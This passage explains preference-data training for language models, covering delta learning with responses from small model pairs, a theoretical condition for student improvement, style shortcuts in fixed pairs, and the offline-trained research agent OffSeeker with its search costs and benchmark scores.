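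The same idea worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and replaced Tülu 3's preference data, which was built using much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write every rejected response, without judging the pairs. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Their method avoided about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling costs and cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original.

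The theory behind this treats the student and both teachers as simple classifiers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. Let $s$ measure how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves with high probability if

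$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s.$$

For example, a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$ are right about 67% and 60%. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student can improve if $s$ is below 0.09. In 1,000 dimensions, unrelated errors would typically give an $s$ of only about 0.02. But language models often train on similar data, so their errors may be related.

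The gap between the two responses has to be large enough. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, making them better added little. Training on pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse, perhaps because it made responses that were better than Tülu's own less likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that strong contrast between responses was critical and that using better models to write them didn't help at first. Its developers combined pairs from a larger and a smaller model with pairs labelled by GPT, because the two kinds improved different abilities.

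A fixed pair of models can also teach the wrong difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how style can give away the label. If the larger model uses some feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

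If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a learner can predict the label with 75% accuracy from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models won't remove this shortcut.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge, and its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they regenerated the responses with single pairs of models, the score fell by an average of 0.1 points. Adding more models without a judge recovered some of the loss for most of the models they tested, so using a variety of models to write the responses helps even without a judge. Geng's delta learning recipe had matched the original data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so it can work well, but not with every model and pair.

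Neither study compares these pairs with the trained model's own samples under the same conditions. The studies show that outside preference data can be cheap and useful, but not that it is better than the model's own samples.

### Research agents and the cost of training online

Fresh samples are especially expensive for agents that search the web, because every new attempt requires more searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with GRPO. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate from published training details that online training cost more than $2,918 in search fees for the agent WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for the agent DeepDive.

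OffSeeker is a research agent trained entirely offline. A Qwen3-8B model first learned to imitate 33,000 successful research attempts by proprietary models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then generated its own attempts, which an AI judge scored, and was trained with DPO on 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts. The preference data were therefore a fixed set of the model's own samples, while the outside data were used in SFT.

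| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, trained online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer each scored higher on three of the six benchmarks, and their averages are almost equal. But they learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training. That effect can vary a lot, as other results listed by Zhou and colleagues show. Online reinforcement learning raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, an agent with 30 billion parameters, by 7 to 16 points on four benchmarks. DeepDive gained at most 3 points on any of three benchmarks and lost slightly on one.

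OffSeeker's reported search cost of zero covers only the training. Its makers still had to collect the research attempts, and their questions required an average of 11.2 tool calls each. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 successful attempts would have cost about $370 if every call had been a search. This estimate excludes discarded attempts, the attempts for DPO and the fees for the proprietary models. The saving is greatest when other developers reuse the data, which Zhou and colleagues have published, whereas online training requires new paid searches every time.
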